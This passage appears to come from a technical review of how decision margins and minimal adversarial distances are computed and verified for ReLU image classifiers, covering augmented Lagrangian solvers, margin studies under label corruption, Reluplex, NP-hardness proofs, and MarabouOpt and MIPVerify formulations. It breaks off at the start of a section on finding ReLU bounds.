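| 3 | 0.96 | 0.992 | 0.032 | 1.4029 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 0.9984 | 0.0064 | 1.4120 |
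| 5 | 0.9984 | 0.99968 | 0.00128 | 1.4138 |
| 6 | 0.99968 | 0.999936 | 0.000256 | 1.4141 |

The gap shrinks fivefold in every round, so ρ never has to grow, and the sixth point passes the 0.001 test.

With a penalty alone (λ fixed at zero), the remaining gap is 4/(1 + 4ρ), so reducing it to 0.001 takes a ρ of about 1,000. L then curves about 4,000 times as sharply across the boundary as along it, compared with 5 times when ρ is 1, and gradient methods make slow progress on such a surface. The multiplier makes such a large ρ unnecessary. Birgin and Martínez (2007), in *Practical Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, describe it as moving the target. If aiming for a gap of 0 left a gap of 0.8, the next attempt aims for −0.8.

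The starting value of ρ affects the running time. The default formula sets ρ in proportion to the objective at the starting point, with a minimum of 10^-6. If the search starts at x, the objective is zero, so ρ starts at the minimum and takes six tenfold increases to reach the value of 1 used in the example.

### The inner optimiser and its guarantee

CCSAQ carries out step 1. It builds a model of L at the current point from the value, the gradient and a quadratic term, (c/2) times the squared length of the step. It then evaluates the real L at the model's minimum. If the model's value there is at least as high as the real one, the model was conservative and CCSAQ accepts the step. Otherwise it raises c, which shortens the step, and tries again.

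In the first round of the example, L is 8 at the origin and its gradient is (−8, −8). With c = 1, and ignoring limits on pixels and step size, the model's minimum is at (8, 8). The model's value there is −56 but L is 520, so CCSAQ rejects the step. With c = 10, the minimum is at (0.8, 0.8), where the model and L both equal 1.6. This point is the solution of the first round, and CCSAQ reaches it in one accepted step because L is quadratic here. In a ReLU network, L changes shape wherever a unit switches on or off, and the search takes more steps.

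The method suits images because its model treats each feature separately and needs no matrix. NLopt also offers SLSQP, which does store a matrix, but its storage grows with the square of the number of features and its time per step with the cube. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so SLSQP would need more than nine million stored numbers and tens of billions of operations per step. NLopt's documentation describes SLSQP as less practical beyond a few thousand parameters.

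The documentation describes the algorithms in CCSAQ's family as "globally convergent", but warns that this means only that they converge to some local minimum from any valid start. The outer loop has a similar limitation. Birgin and Martínez prove that it reaches a global solution if every inner minimisation is global, up to a tolerance. With an ordinary inner optimiser they prove much less, and the loop may settle at a point where the classes don't tie but small steps no longer reduce the gap. Their theorems for the ordinary case also assume smooth functions, and ReLU networks are not smooth.

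The inner minimisation matters because the global minimum of L gives a lower bound on the pairwise margin. At any tie the gap is zero, so the last two terms of L are zero and L equals the squared distance. The global minimum of L therefore cannot exceed the squared pairwise margin. In the linear example, the first round's minimum is 1.6, which proves that no tie is closer than √1.6, or 1.265. The second round's minimum is 1.984, which raises the bound to 1.409. A solver that could guarantee the global minimum of L for a neural network would get a lower bound with every round. CCSAQ finds only a local minimum, and for a network L may have lower minima elsewhere, so its result does not prove a bound.

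### How many problems, and how long

Theunissen and colleagues took 10,000 random training samples for each network. They give the number of problems as

11 sizes × 3 initialisations × 3 training sets × 9 rivals × 10,000 samples = 8,910,000.

They write that this is the count "for both the MNIST and CIFAR10 models", which could mean the total or the count for each. The product includes a factor of three for the clean, mislabelled and noisy training sets, but no factor for the two image collections. So 8.91 million is more likely the number of problems per collection, which would make 17.82 million altogether. They spread the work over 240 CPU cores on 10 servers, which is easy because each problem can be solved independently.

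For any study of this kind, the running time is

networks × samples × (classes − 1) × time per solve ÷ cores.

Theunissen and colleagues do not report the time per solve. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary needed under a second for most of their networks, so one second is a reasonable assumption for illustration. The table uses that time in every row except row two, and counts one image collection.

| Version of the study | Problems | Core-hours | Time on 240 cores |
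|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 8.91 million | 2,475 | 10 hours |
| As designed, 10 seconds per solve | 8.91 million | 24,750 | 4.3 days |
| All 55,000 MNIST training images | 49 million | 13,613 | 2.4 days |
| 1,000 classes instead of 10 | 989 million | 274,725 | 48 days |
| 500 samples per network | 0.45 million | 124 | 31 minutes |
| One rival per sample | 0.99 million | 275 | 1.1 hours |

With 1,000 classes, each sample must be compared against 999 other classes, which gives 111 times as many problems as with 10 classes. The computation would grow by more than that, because datasets with that many classes usually have larger images and need larger networks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 49 times as many features as a CIFAR-10 image.

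The time per solve also varies too widely within the study for one figure to describe it. An MNIST network with 100 hidden units has about 79,000 weights and one with 10,000 units has 7.9 million, so each evaluation of the wider network takes a hundred times as much arithmetic. If the number of steps is similar, the few widest networks account for most of the computation.

### What can be cut

The number of samples is the easiest thing to reduce. Going from 10,000 to 500 cuts the computation by a factor of 20 and makes the statistical error of a mean about 4.5 times larger. But about 1,000 of 10,000 random CIFAR-10 samples are corrupted, so 500 would include only about 50 corrupted ones, which is few for describing the shape of a distribution.

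Searching against fewer rival classes reduces the computation by up to a factor of nine here and 999 with a thousand classes. It is more careful to start with the rival that has the smallest first-order estimate, and use the distance found for it as a cutoff for the others, than to test only the runner-up. In the linear example, the distance from x grows in every round until it reaches the margin. If a search against another rival behaves the same way and has passed the cutoff, there is little point in finishing it. For a network this is only a rule of thumb, because a later round may jump to a point closer to x.

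Looser tolerances save less computation than one might expect. In the linear example, accepting a gap of 0.01 would end the search after four rounds instead of six and give a distance 0.16% too short. Birgin and Martínez note that augmented Lagrangian methods generally gain accuracy at a steady rate, whereas interior-point methods speed up close to the solution. They tested a combination that runs the augmented Lagrangian method to modest accuracy, then finishes with a faster local method.

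Cutting the inputs, as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did with wavelet coefficients, is open only to someone who can choose how to train the network.

The first-order estimate saves the most computation because it avoids solving the optimisation problem. Mouton repeated the comparison with this estimate, using only the runner-up class. The mean margins were nearly identical to those from the optimiser, slightly smaller on MNIST and slightly larger on CIFAR-10, and all the trends stayed the same. This is surprising because Yousefzadeh and O'Leary measured errors of up to 20-fold. Their network had 12 hidden layers of smooth units, while Mouton's MNIST networks have a single layer of ReLUs, which a linear function can probably approximate over a longer distance. Errors in both directions can also cancel in a mean. The estimate would have been enough at least for the averages in this study. Mouton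 later judged the optimiser infeasible for a comparison of 550 networks and used a measure that takes less computation.

### What happened to the margins

Mean margins grew with network size in every set, for both clean and corrupted samples. Held-out accuracy also grew, so in this controlled setting a larger mean margin was associated with better generalisation.

Within a network, however, mislabelled images and noise images both had smaller margins on average than the clean images. Clean images had much smaller margins in networks trained with wrong labels than in networks trained on clean data, at every network size. Noise images had little effect on the margins of clean images. On MNIST they reduced these margins in the smaller networks, but the difference disappeared as the networks grew.

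Held-out accuracy on MNIST showed the same division. Wrong labels clearly reduced it, while noise images hardly affected it. Theunissen and colleagues conclude that only label corruption significantly affects generalisation. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this less well, because networks trained with noise images did noticeably worse than those trained on clean data. They suggest that noise images are closer to the real images in CIFAR-10 than in MNIST.

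The margins on CIFAR-10 were smaller than on MNIST, although Euclidean distances tend to be larger in 3,072 dimensions than in 784. Theunissen and colleagues attribute this to overlap between CIFAR-10's classes, which brings the boundary closer to the images.

Most of the margin distributions were right-skewed, with many small margins and a long tail of large ones, so the mean was higher than the typical margin. The skew was stronger on CIFAR-10. The exception was noise images on MNIST, whose margins followed a narrow, roughly normal distribution, as if every network had much the same boundary around each image. The margins of mislabelled MNIST images varied far more, and some were close to zero in larger networks.

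These differences are a problem when ranking networks by average margin. Suppose clean images have a mean margin of 2 in two networks. If a fifth of the first network's training set is noise images with a mean margin of 1, and the second's is all clean, their averages are 1.8 and 2. The second network ranks higher, although on MNIST the two may generalise equally well. Theunissen and colleagues conclude that comparing averages is fair only if the networks have fitted similar proportions of each kind of sample. These proportions can differ even without deliberate corruption, for example when two networks have fitted their training data to different degrees.

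### Distance to the nearest differently labelled image

A wrong label can shrink a margin because it can leave an image close to others with a different label. If two training images with different labels are a distance d apart, and a network classifies both as labelled, its prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between them. Their two margins therefore add up to at most d, and at least one of them is d/2 or less. This means an image's margin can't exceed the distance to its nearest differently labelled neighbour. Theunissen and colleagues call this distance the maximum margin.

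A 4 labelled 7 sits among other 4s, nearly all of which have a different label, so the ceiling on its margin is very low. A correctly labelled 4 is affected only if one of its close neighbours is mislabelled. This would explain why wrong labels reduce the margins of clean images too, and why they reduce those of mislabelled images more.

Theunissen and colleagues checked the ceilings of 10,000 training images before and after label corruption. Many ceilings fell drastically on MNIST, but most fell only slightly on CIFAR-10, partly because fewer labels were wrong. For one of the largest MNIST networks, they also compared the 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled images with the smallest margins. The pairs that lay closest together tended to have the smallest margins, though this pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10.

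Mouton then tested the explanation directly by plotting each image's margin against its ceiling, for the largest network of each kind trained with wrong labels. A straight line accounted for 17% of the variation in margins on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10. The margins were about a tenth of their ceilings, whereas a boundary midway between neighbours would make them about half. Proximity plays a part, but most of the variation has another source. Mouton suspects that distance along particular directions in the data matters more than distance over all pixels, but does not settle the question.

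This explanation fails for noise images. On MNIST, they lie at least 10 units from any differently labelled image, much farther than clean images do, but their margins are smaller than those of clean images. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that training does little to push the boundary away from such an isolated point once the network has fitted it. They did not test this, and they say their argument is weaker than the one for wrong labels.

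### Which findings survive a solver that misses the nearest tie

In a later chapter, Mouton ran this solver on 500 training images for each of ten other CIFAR-10 networks, as a baseline for a modified version of DeepFool. With reduced step sizes, the modified DeepFool found shorter mean distances, so at least some of the solver's answers were not minimal. The study of corrupted data used the same solver on similar networks.

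Such misses can only overstate a margin, so some of the findings hold despite them. If the solver found a tie very close to a mislabelled image, the true margin is at least that small. The measured margins are also about ten times smaller than their ceilings, and a better solver could only widen that difference. The accuracy results do not depend on the solver.

Comparisons between groups are less secure. The solver probably overstates large margins more than small ones, because a longer path crosses more of the network's linear pieces and gives the search more chances to go wrong. This would inflate the margins of clean images, which are larger, more than those of spoiled images, so part of the difference between the groups would come from the solver. If wider networks are harder to search, solver error could also account for some of the growth of margins with network size. The long tail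 of large margins is uncertain too, because failed searches would end up there. Random misses would also weaken the relation between margin and ceiling, so 17% and 11% may be too low.

The first-order estimate offers some reassurance because it involves no search that can get stuck, yet it produced the same order of groups and the same growth with size. It has errors of its own, and an artefact could affect both methods, since both start from the gradient at the image, as in the one-ReLU example. But such an artefact seems unlikely to explain a pattern this consistent across two image collections and two types of network. The order of the groups and the growth with size are probably real, but the exact shapes of the distributions are less reliable.

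Because these networks use ReLUs, a complete verifier could in principle compute certified margins for a sample of images and show how often the optimiser missed the minimum and by how much. The narrowest MNIST networks, with 100 hidden units, are close in size to the network for which Carlini and colleagues had proven minima, but the widest have 10,000 units.

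## Reluplex: proving a margin minimal, and why that is hard in the worst case

The optimisers in the last two sections find ties, but they cannot show that no closer tie exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a complete verifier that can. It takes a ReLU network, linear conditions on its input and linear conditions on its output, and determines whether any input meets them all. To check a margin, we use it to search for an input within distance r of x that gives a rival class a logit at least as high as the predicted class's. Reluplex either returns such an input or proves that none exists in that region.

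### Simplex with ReLU pairs

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear equations whose variables have lower and upper limits. Simplex starts from values that satisfy the equations but may break some of the limits. It then moves one variable at a time back inside its limits and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. If a variable is out of range and every variable that could bring it back is already at its limit, the system has no solution.

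The weighted sums in a network are linear equations, but the ReLUs are not. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from max(0, input). It first uses simplex steps to bring every variable within its bounds. Then it picks a ReLU whose output is still wrong and changes one of the two values to match the other. This may push other variables out of bounds, which further simplex steps correct.

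Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that feeds x to one ReLU and −x to another and adds their outputs. They ask whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero.

1. The network's output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so the first ReLU's output rises to 0.5.
3. That ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, so its input rises to 0.5.
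4. Its input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The second ReLU's input must equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, which is correct for a negative input.

All the conditions now hold, and x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex never had to consider the two states of either ReLU separately.

Repairs don't always converge. The one-ReLU network from the first section has the logit gap g(x) = 1 − 0.5x − 3·max(0, −x − 0.5), and its margin at x = 0 is 1. Suppose we look for a tie within 0.9 of x = 0. The gap there is 1, and raising the ReLU's output to 0.33 closes it. Matching the ReLU's input to that output moves x to −0.83, which reopens the gap to 0.42. Closing it again requires an output of 0.47 and therefore x = −0.97, which is outside the radius.

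Reluplex splits the problem into two cases once it has repaired the same ReLU five times. In the inactive case, the ReLU outputs zero and x is at least −0.5, so the gap is at least 0.55. In the active case, x lies between −0.9 and −0.5, and the gap is at least 0.25. Simplex finds that neither case has a solution, which proves that there is no tie within 0.9.

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of ReLU states, or about 10^90. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by computing bounds on each ReLU's input as it searches. If the bounds exclude zero, the ReLU's state is fixed and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. When a case is impossible, Reluplex also identifies the earlier split that caused the contradiction, so it can undo several splits at once.

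These proofs use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can accumulate. Katz and colleagues measured the error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded 10^-6, but they say this does not strictly guarantee a correct answer. Exact arithmetic would guarantee one but is at least ten times slower.

### From yes or no to a margin

Binary search turns these answers into a distance, as in the first section. The number of queries depends on the starting ceiling and the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, a search takes six halvings from a ceiling of 0.063 and thirteen from a ceiling of 7.5.

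Whether Reluplex can check a margin also depends on the norm. An l-infinity ball only puts limits on each feature, which simplex handles directly. The l1 norm needs absolute values, which Carlini and colleagues wrote as |z| = max(0, 2z) − z, adding one ReLU per feature. Euclidean distance is not piecewise linear, so Reluplex cannot check the l2 margins that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary or Theunissen and colleagues computed.

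Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers, and scores five possible manoeuvres. For one network, they took five input points and checked whether any point within a given l-infinity radius of each changes the recommended manoeuvre. The table shows the answers and running times for three of these points.

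| Radius | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no, 57 s | no, 1 s | no, 6 s |
| 0.025 | no, 609 s | no, 53 s | no, 221 s |
| 0.05 | yes, 24 s | no, 99 s | no, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | yes, 239 s | no, 436 s | no, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | yes, 135 s | no, 863 s | no, 14,560 s |

The margin of input 1 is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05, while inputs 3 and 5 have margins above 0.1. The five queries for input 5 took 5.7 hours in total and gave only a lower bound.

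The time Reluplex needs to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given radius rises steeply with the radius, probably because a larger region leaves more ReLUs unstable. It can be much quicker when an example does exist, since it stops at the first one it finds. A binary search is therefore likely to spend most of its time on queries just below the margin.

Reluplex performed well for 2017. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, it solved each in at most 93 seconds. The best of four general-purpose logic solvers solved two, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Gurobi used a crude integer-programming formulation, and MIPVerify later outperformed Reluplex with a better one.

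### Why the question is NP-complete

Some of the difficulty comes from the problem itself, so any program would face it. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions is NP-complete, although their proof needed repairs.

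The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three conditions with "or", such as "A or not B or C". The task is to choose true or false for every variable so that every clause holds. Write a, b and c for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU can then evaluate the example clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c) = 1 − max(0, b − a − c).

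The clause is false only when a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, which gives y = 0. The other seven assignments give y = 1. For a formula with m clauses, the network computes one such y per clause and adds them up. The sum equals m exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause, so a fast method for finding an input with output m would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but linear conditions can only keep inputs between 0 and 1, which also allows fractions. For example, the eight clauses that combine A, B and C with every pattern of "not" have no solution together, because each true/false assignment violates exactly one of them. But at a = b = c = ½, the three terms of every clause add up to 1.5, so every y is 1 and the sum is 8, as if all the clauses were satisfied.

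Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions by adding a small circuit for each input x that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that x = 2ε gives 0 and passes the test. Every other x between 0 and 1 also passes, so the circuit excludes no fractions and the eight-clause formula would still appear to have a solution. Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes |x − ½| − ½, which two ReLUs can do, and requires the result to be exactly 0, which is true only when x is 0 or 1.

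Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, the part meant to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had argued that a proposed input can be checked by running the network on it, but they overlooked the possibility that every solution has too many digits to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead check a proposed state, active or inactive, for each ReLU. Fixing these states leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time and, if it has a solution, has one of polynomial length. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many inputs the network has.

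They then showed that the problem stays hard for very simple networks. One hidden layer and one output are enough. So are weights and biases that take only three values: one negative, one positive and zero. For the example clause, the one-layer network computes

h(a, b, c) = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − max(0, b − a − c),

and the question is whether h reaches 1.5 when all inputs lie between 0 and 1. The first three terms reach 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the last term then subtracts 1 if the clause fails.

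To turn this into a margin problem, we can give class 1 a constant logit of 1.5 and class 2 the logit h, and start from the point where all three inputs are ½. There h is 0, so class 1 leads by 1.5. Any change smaller than ½ in l-infinity keeps h below 1.5, so no tie can be closer than ½. A tie at exactly ½ exists if and only if some assignment satisfies the clause. The same construction works for any 3-SAT formula, so computing l-infinity margins exactly is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT, even with one hidden layer and two classes.

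Approximating the margin is also hard in the worst case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can give a lower bound on the l1 margin that is guaranteed to be within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true margin for a network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons that factor is about 9. The proof uses set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible, which is known to be hard to approximate. The theorem limits guarantees that hold for every network, and bounds on particular networks can be much closer. On small networks, the paper's fast algorithms gave lower bounds within a factor of two to three of the minima from Reluplex and ran more than 10,000 times faster.

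### Worst cases and ordinary networks

Unless P = NP, NP-completeness means that some networks are hard to verify, but a given trained network may not be one of them. On the ACAS Xu properties, for example, Reluplex needed between 21 and 69 levels of nested splits, averaged over the networks for each property, while the worst case would be 300.

The hardness proofs also let the number of input features grow with the formula, so they don't show that the problem is hard when that number is fixed. One can list the network's linear pieces, solve a linear program in each and keep the nearest point where the two classes tie. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the number of pieces of order n^(hd), for h hidden layers of n ReLUs and d input features. This is polynomial in n if h and d are both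 fixed.

The exponent makes the number of pieces given by the formula grow quickly with depth. With five features and one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs, the formula gives about 300 million pieces, which a computer could work through. With six such layers, as in ACAS Xu, it gives about 10^51. For an MNIST image with 784 features, the formula doesn't help even with one layer, because counting the ReLU states gives a smaller number.

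Froese and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better than this enumeration in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Reducing the number of features is not enough by itself, because verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input feature if the depth can grow.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification can stay hard even when random noise disturbs finely balanced weights, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. In its setting, an adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 2^-11, about 0.0005, then shifts every weight and bias. Under that assumption, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every network the adversary could pick.

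The proof starts from formulas that either have a solution or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated by every assignment. The gap in the network's output between the two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, so the noise rarely changes the answer. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The only way to find out is to run verifiers on them.

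### Proven minima for ten digits

Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to prove margins minimal for a small digit classifier. They did so because attacks had broken more than half of the defences against adversarial examples accepted at a major conference in 2018. With proven minima, researchers could measure how close an attack comes to the best possible and check whether a defence actually moves the boundary.

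Carlini and colleagues used a network with three layers of 24 ReLUs, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They also used a copy trained with the adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. For each of ten MNIST test images, Carlini and colleagues targeted each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 runs per network and norm. The binary searches started from adversarial examples found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method. The network had to predict the target class, so these are pairwise margins under the definition that allows no third class to score highest.

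| Network and norm | Runs finished, of 90 | Mean attack distance | Mean proven minimum | Mean improvement per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, l1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The distances are averages over the finished runs. Carlini and colleagues disregard the l1 result for the ordinary network because only six runs finished. The l1 runs were slower because the absolute values add 784 ReLUs to a network that has 72, and because the larger starting distances require more queries.

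They conclude that iterative attacks typically come within about 12% of the optimum. For many images, however, the proven minimum was 30% or 40% below the distance the attack found, so the attack overstated the margin by roughly 40% to 70%.

The errors could be larger in the runs that did not finish. Over all 90 runs on the ordinary network, the l-infinity improvement falls to 6%, but only because the upper bounds in the runs that timed out stayed close to the attack's result. The tolerance of 0.001 also matters, since it is nearly 3% of an average minimum of 0.038.

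To evaluate the defence, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 l-infinity runs that finished on both networks. Adversarial training raised the average minimal margin from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The gap between attack and minimum was about the same on both networks, so the training did more than teach the network to resist one kind of attack. This proves that, on average, the boundary moved away from these images. The result covers only a tiny network and 35 pairs of image and target, and in 7 of those pairs the trained network had a smaller margin than the ordinary one, by 12.8% on average.

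The trained network was also easier to verify, although its margins were larger. Eighty-one of its l-infinity runs finished, against 38 for the ordinary network. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the trained network made less use of its ReLUs. They counted how many changed state between each image and its adversarial example, found no significant difference between the networks, and left the question open. This count may be the wrong measure, because a verifier has to deal with every ReLU that could change state anywhere in the region, and comparing two points reveals little about how many there are.

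### Minimising the distance directly

Each query in a binary search starts from scratch, even though its region overlaps with those of earlier queries. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the series of queries with a single search. Its method, MarabouOpt, extends Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

MarabouOpt uses branch and bound. Each branch fixes the states of some ReLUs and relaxes the rest, requiring only that a ReLU's output be at least zero and at least its input. Minimising the distance under these looser rules is a linear program, and its answer is a lower bound on the distance to any tie in that branch. There are three possibilities:

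- If the bound is no better than the closest tie found so far, MarabouOpt discards the branch.
- If the solution happens to satisfy every ReLU exactly, it is a real tie and the nearest one in the branch.
- Otherwise, MarabouOpt splits on another ReLU.

MarabouOpt solves the one-ReLU network with three linear programs. The first relaxes the ReLU, which allows its output to be 0.33 at x = 0. That makes the two classes tie without moving the input, so the first lower bound on the margin is 0. This solution violates the ReLU constraint, so MarabouOpt splits the problem into two cases. The active case gives a tie at x = −1, at distance 1. The inactive case gives a lower bound of 2, so it can't contain a closer tie, and the margin is 1. Binary search took eleven queries to get within 0.001 of this margin.

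Strong and colleagues compared MarabouOpt with MIPVerify and with binary search on Marabou. Each problem ran on one processor with a two-hour limit. In two of the four problem sets, the task was to find a smallest change to the input. In the other two, it was to find the largest value of some output within a region, which is related to finding a margin but is not the same problem.

| Problems | Number | Solved by MIPVerify | Solved by binary search | Solved by MarabouOpt |
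|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest l-infinity change | 200 | 61 | 29 | 14 |
| ACAS Xu, smallest change to one input | 225 | 138 | 123 | 174 |
| ACAS Xu, largest output | 180 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Aircraft taxiing, largest output | 180 | 180 | 120 | 126 |

MarabouOpt beat binary search on three of the four sets, but it came last on the MNIST set, the only one where the task is to find an ordinary margin. Strong and colleagues describe binary search's wins as surprising and leave them for further study. One possible reason is that binary search can start with a small region, where fewer ReLUs are unstable, and may never need to examine the full region, whereas MarabouOpt computes its bounds over the full region from the start.

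The MNIST networks had between 100 and 800 ReLUs in 10 or 20 layers, and the search was limited to a distance of 0.05 from each image. Even so, the best of the three programs solved fewer than a third of the problems. Two of the solved cases, both on the smallest network, had minimum changes of 0.001 and 0.048, so the same network can be almost fifty times more robust around one image than around another.

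## MIPVerify: the margin as a mixed-integer program

In the comparison by Strong and colleagues, MIPVerify solved more than twice as many MNIST margin problems as either of the tools descended from Reluplex. MIPVerify, by Tjeng and colleagues, translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1, and uses Gurobi to do the search. Gurobi had done poorly when Katz and colleagues tried it. It does better in MIPVerify because of how the mixed-integer program describes each ReLU and how much MIPVerify works out before the search starts.

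### A ReLU as four inequalities

Let z be the weighted sum arriving at a ReLU and y its output. Suppose we have proved that z stays between a negative number l and a positive number u over the whole search region. One binary variable a and four inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

1. y ≥ 0
2. y ≥ z
3. y ≤ u·a
4. y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

To prove this, we consider the two values of a in turn. If a = 0, the third inequality gives y ≤ 0, and the first then forces y = 0. The second becomes z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which holds because z is never below l. So a = 0 describes the inactive state, with z between l and 0 and an output of zero.

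If a = 1, the fourth inequality gives y ≤ z, and the second then forces y = z. The first requires z ≥ 0, and the third holds because z is never above u. So a = 1 describes the active state. Every z between l and u fits at least one of the two cases, and the inequalities allow only y = max(0, z).

The proof holds only if l and u are true bounds on z. If z could fall to −2 but the program used l = −1, the fourth inequality would exclude valid inputs in the inactive case. If the nearest tie were among them, the solver would report a margin that is too large.

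The program replaces a ReLU with y = z if l ≥ 0, because it is always active, and with y = 0 if u ≤ 0. Only the remaining, unstable ReLUs need a binary variable.

The rest of the pairwise problem is already linear. Equations link each layer's weighted sums to the previous layer's outputs, and each pixel has a lower and an upper limit. The constraint f_j(x') ≥ f_i(x') requires the rival's logit to be at least as large as the predicted class's, and the two are equal at the nearest point that satisfies it. With ten classes, eight more inequalities can keep third classes from scoring higher than the rival. Searching over all rivals at once requires the maximum of their logits, which adds one binary variable per rival.

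The norm enters through the objective:

- For l-infinity, add one variable t, require t ≥ x'_k − x_k and t ≥ x_k − x'_k for every feature k, and minimise t. The solver pushes t down until it equals the largest change.
- For l1, give each feature its own variable with the same two inequalities, and minimise the sum.
- For l2, minimise the sum of (x'_k − x_k)². The constraints stay linear, but the objective is quadratic, so the solver must handle mixed-integer quadratic programs.

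None of these adds a binary variable, whereas Reluplex needed extra ReLUs for l1 and could not handle l2.

### Branching on the binary variables

The solver uses branch and bound, as MarabouOpt does, but splits on the binary variables. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program whose optimum is a lower bound on the margin. If every a comes out as 0 or 1, the solution is a real tie. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional a and repeats the process for a = 0 and for a = 1. The search ends when the lowest bound among the open cases is within a tolerance of the distance to the nearest tie found.

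The relaxation also has a geometric description. If we multiply the third inequality by −l and the fourth by u and add them, a cancels:

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This upper bound on y is the line from (z, y) = (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, it forms a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. MarabouOpt's relaxation has only the last two conditions, so y has no upper bound there. Here it does, and the bound depends on l and u.

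The one-ReLU network from the first section has the logit gap 1 − 0.5x − 3·max(0, −x − 0.5), and its prediction at x = 0 is class 1. Suppose x can range from −3 to 3. Then z = −x − 0.5 lies between l = −3.5 and u = 2.5. The program is

minimise t, subject to t ≥ x, t ≥ −x, 3y ≥ 1 − 0.5x,

plus the four inequalities. The relaxation has a solution at x = 0. The classes tie there if y = 1/3, and the ceiling at x = 0 is 1.25, so the relaxation permits it. The first lower bound is therefore 0, which we knew already.

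The solver then splits on a. Setting a = 0 gives the tie at x = 2, and setting a = 1 gives the tie at x = −1. No fractional values remain, so the margin is 1.

### The same program in a smaller region

The search region determines l and u, so a smaller region lowers the upper bound on y. Limiting x to [−r, r] gives l = −r − 0.5 and u = r − 0.5. The table shows what the first relaxation proves, before any branching, for several values of r.

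| r | l | u | Highest y allowed at x = 0 | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −1.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −1.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | no solution, so no tie within 0.9 |

A tie at x = 0 requires an output of at least 1/3. For r = 3 and r = 2, the upper limit on the output is well above 1/3, so the bound is useless. At r = 1, a single linear program with the same four inequalities gives the exact margin. Most of the improvement comes between r = 1.1 and r = 1.

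Keeping l and u separate can also tighten the relaxation. Three of the four earlier integer-programming verifiers that Tjeng and colleagues discuss used one number M, the larger of −l and u, in place of both. The ceiling then becomes (z + M)/2. At r = 1, M is 1.5 and the ceiling at x = 0 rises from 0.25 to 0.5, which is enough for a tie. The lower bound falls from 1 back to 0, although the program with M still describes the ReLU exactly when a is 0 or 1.

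### Finding the limits

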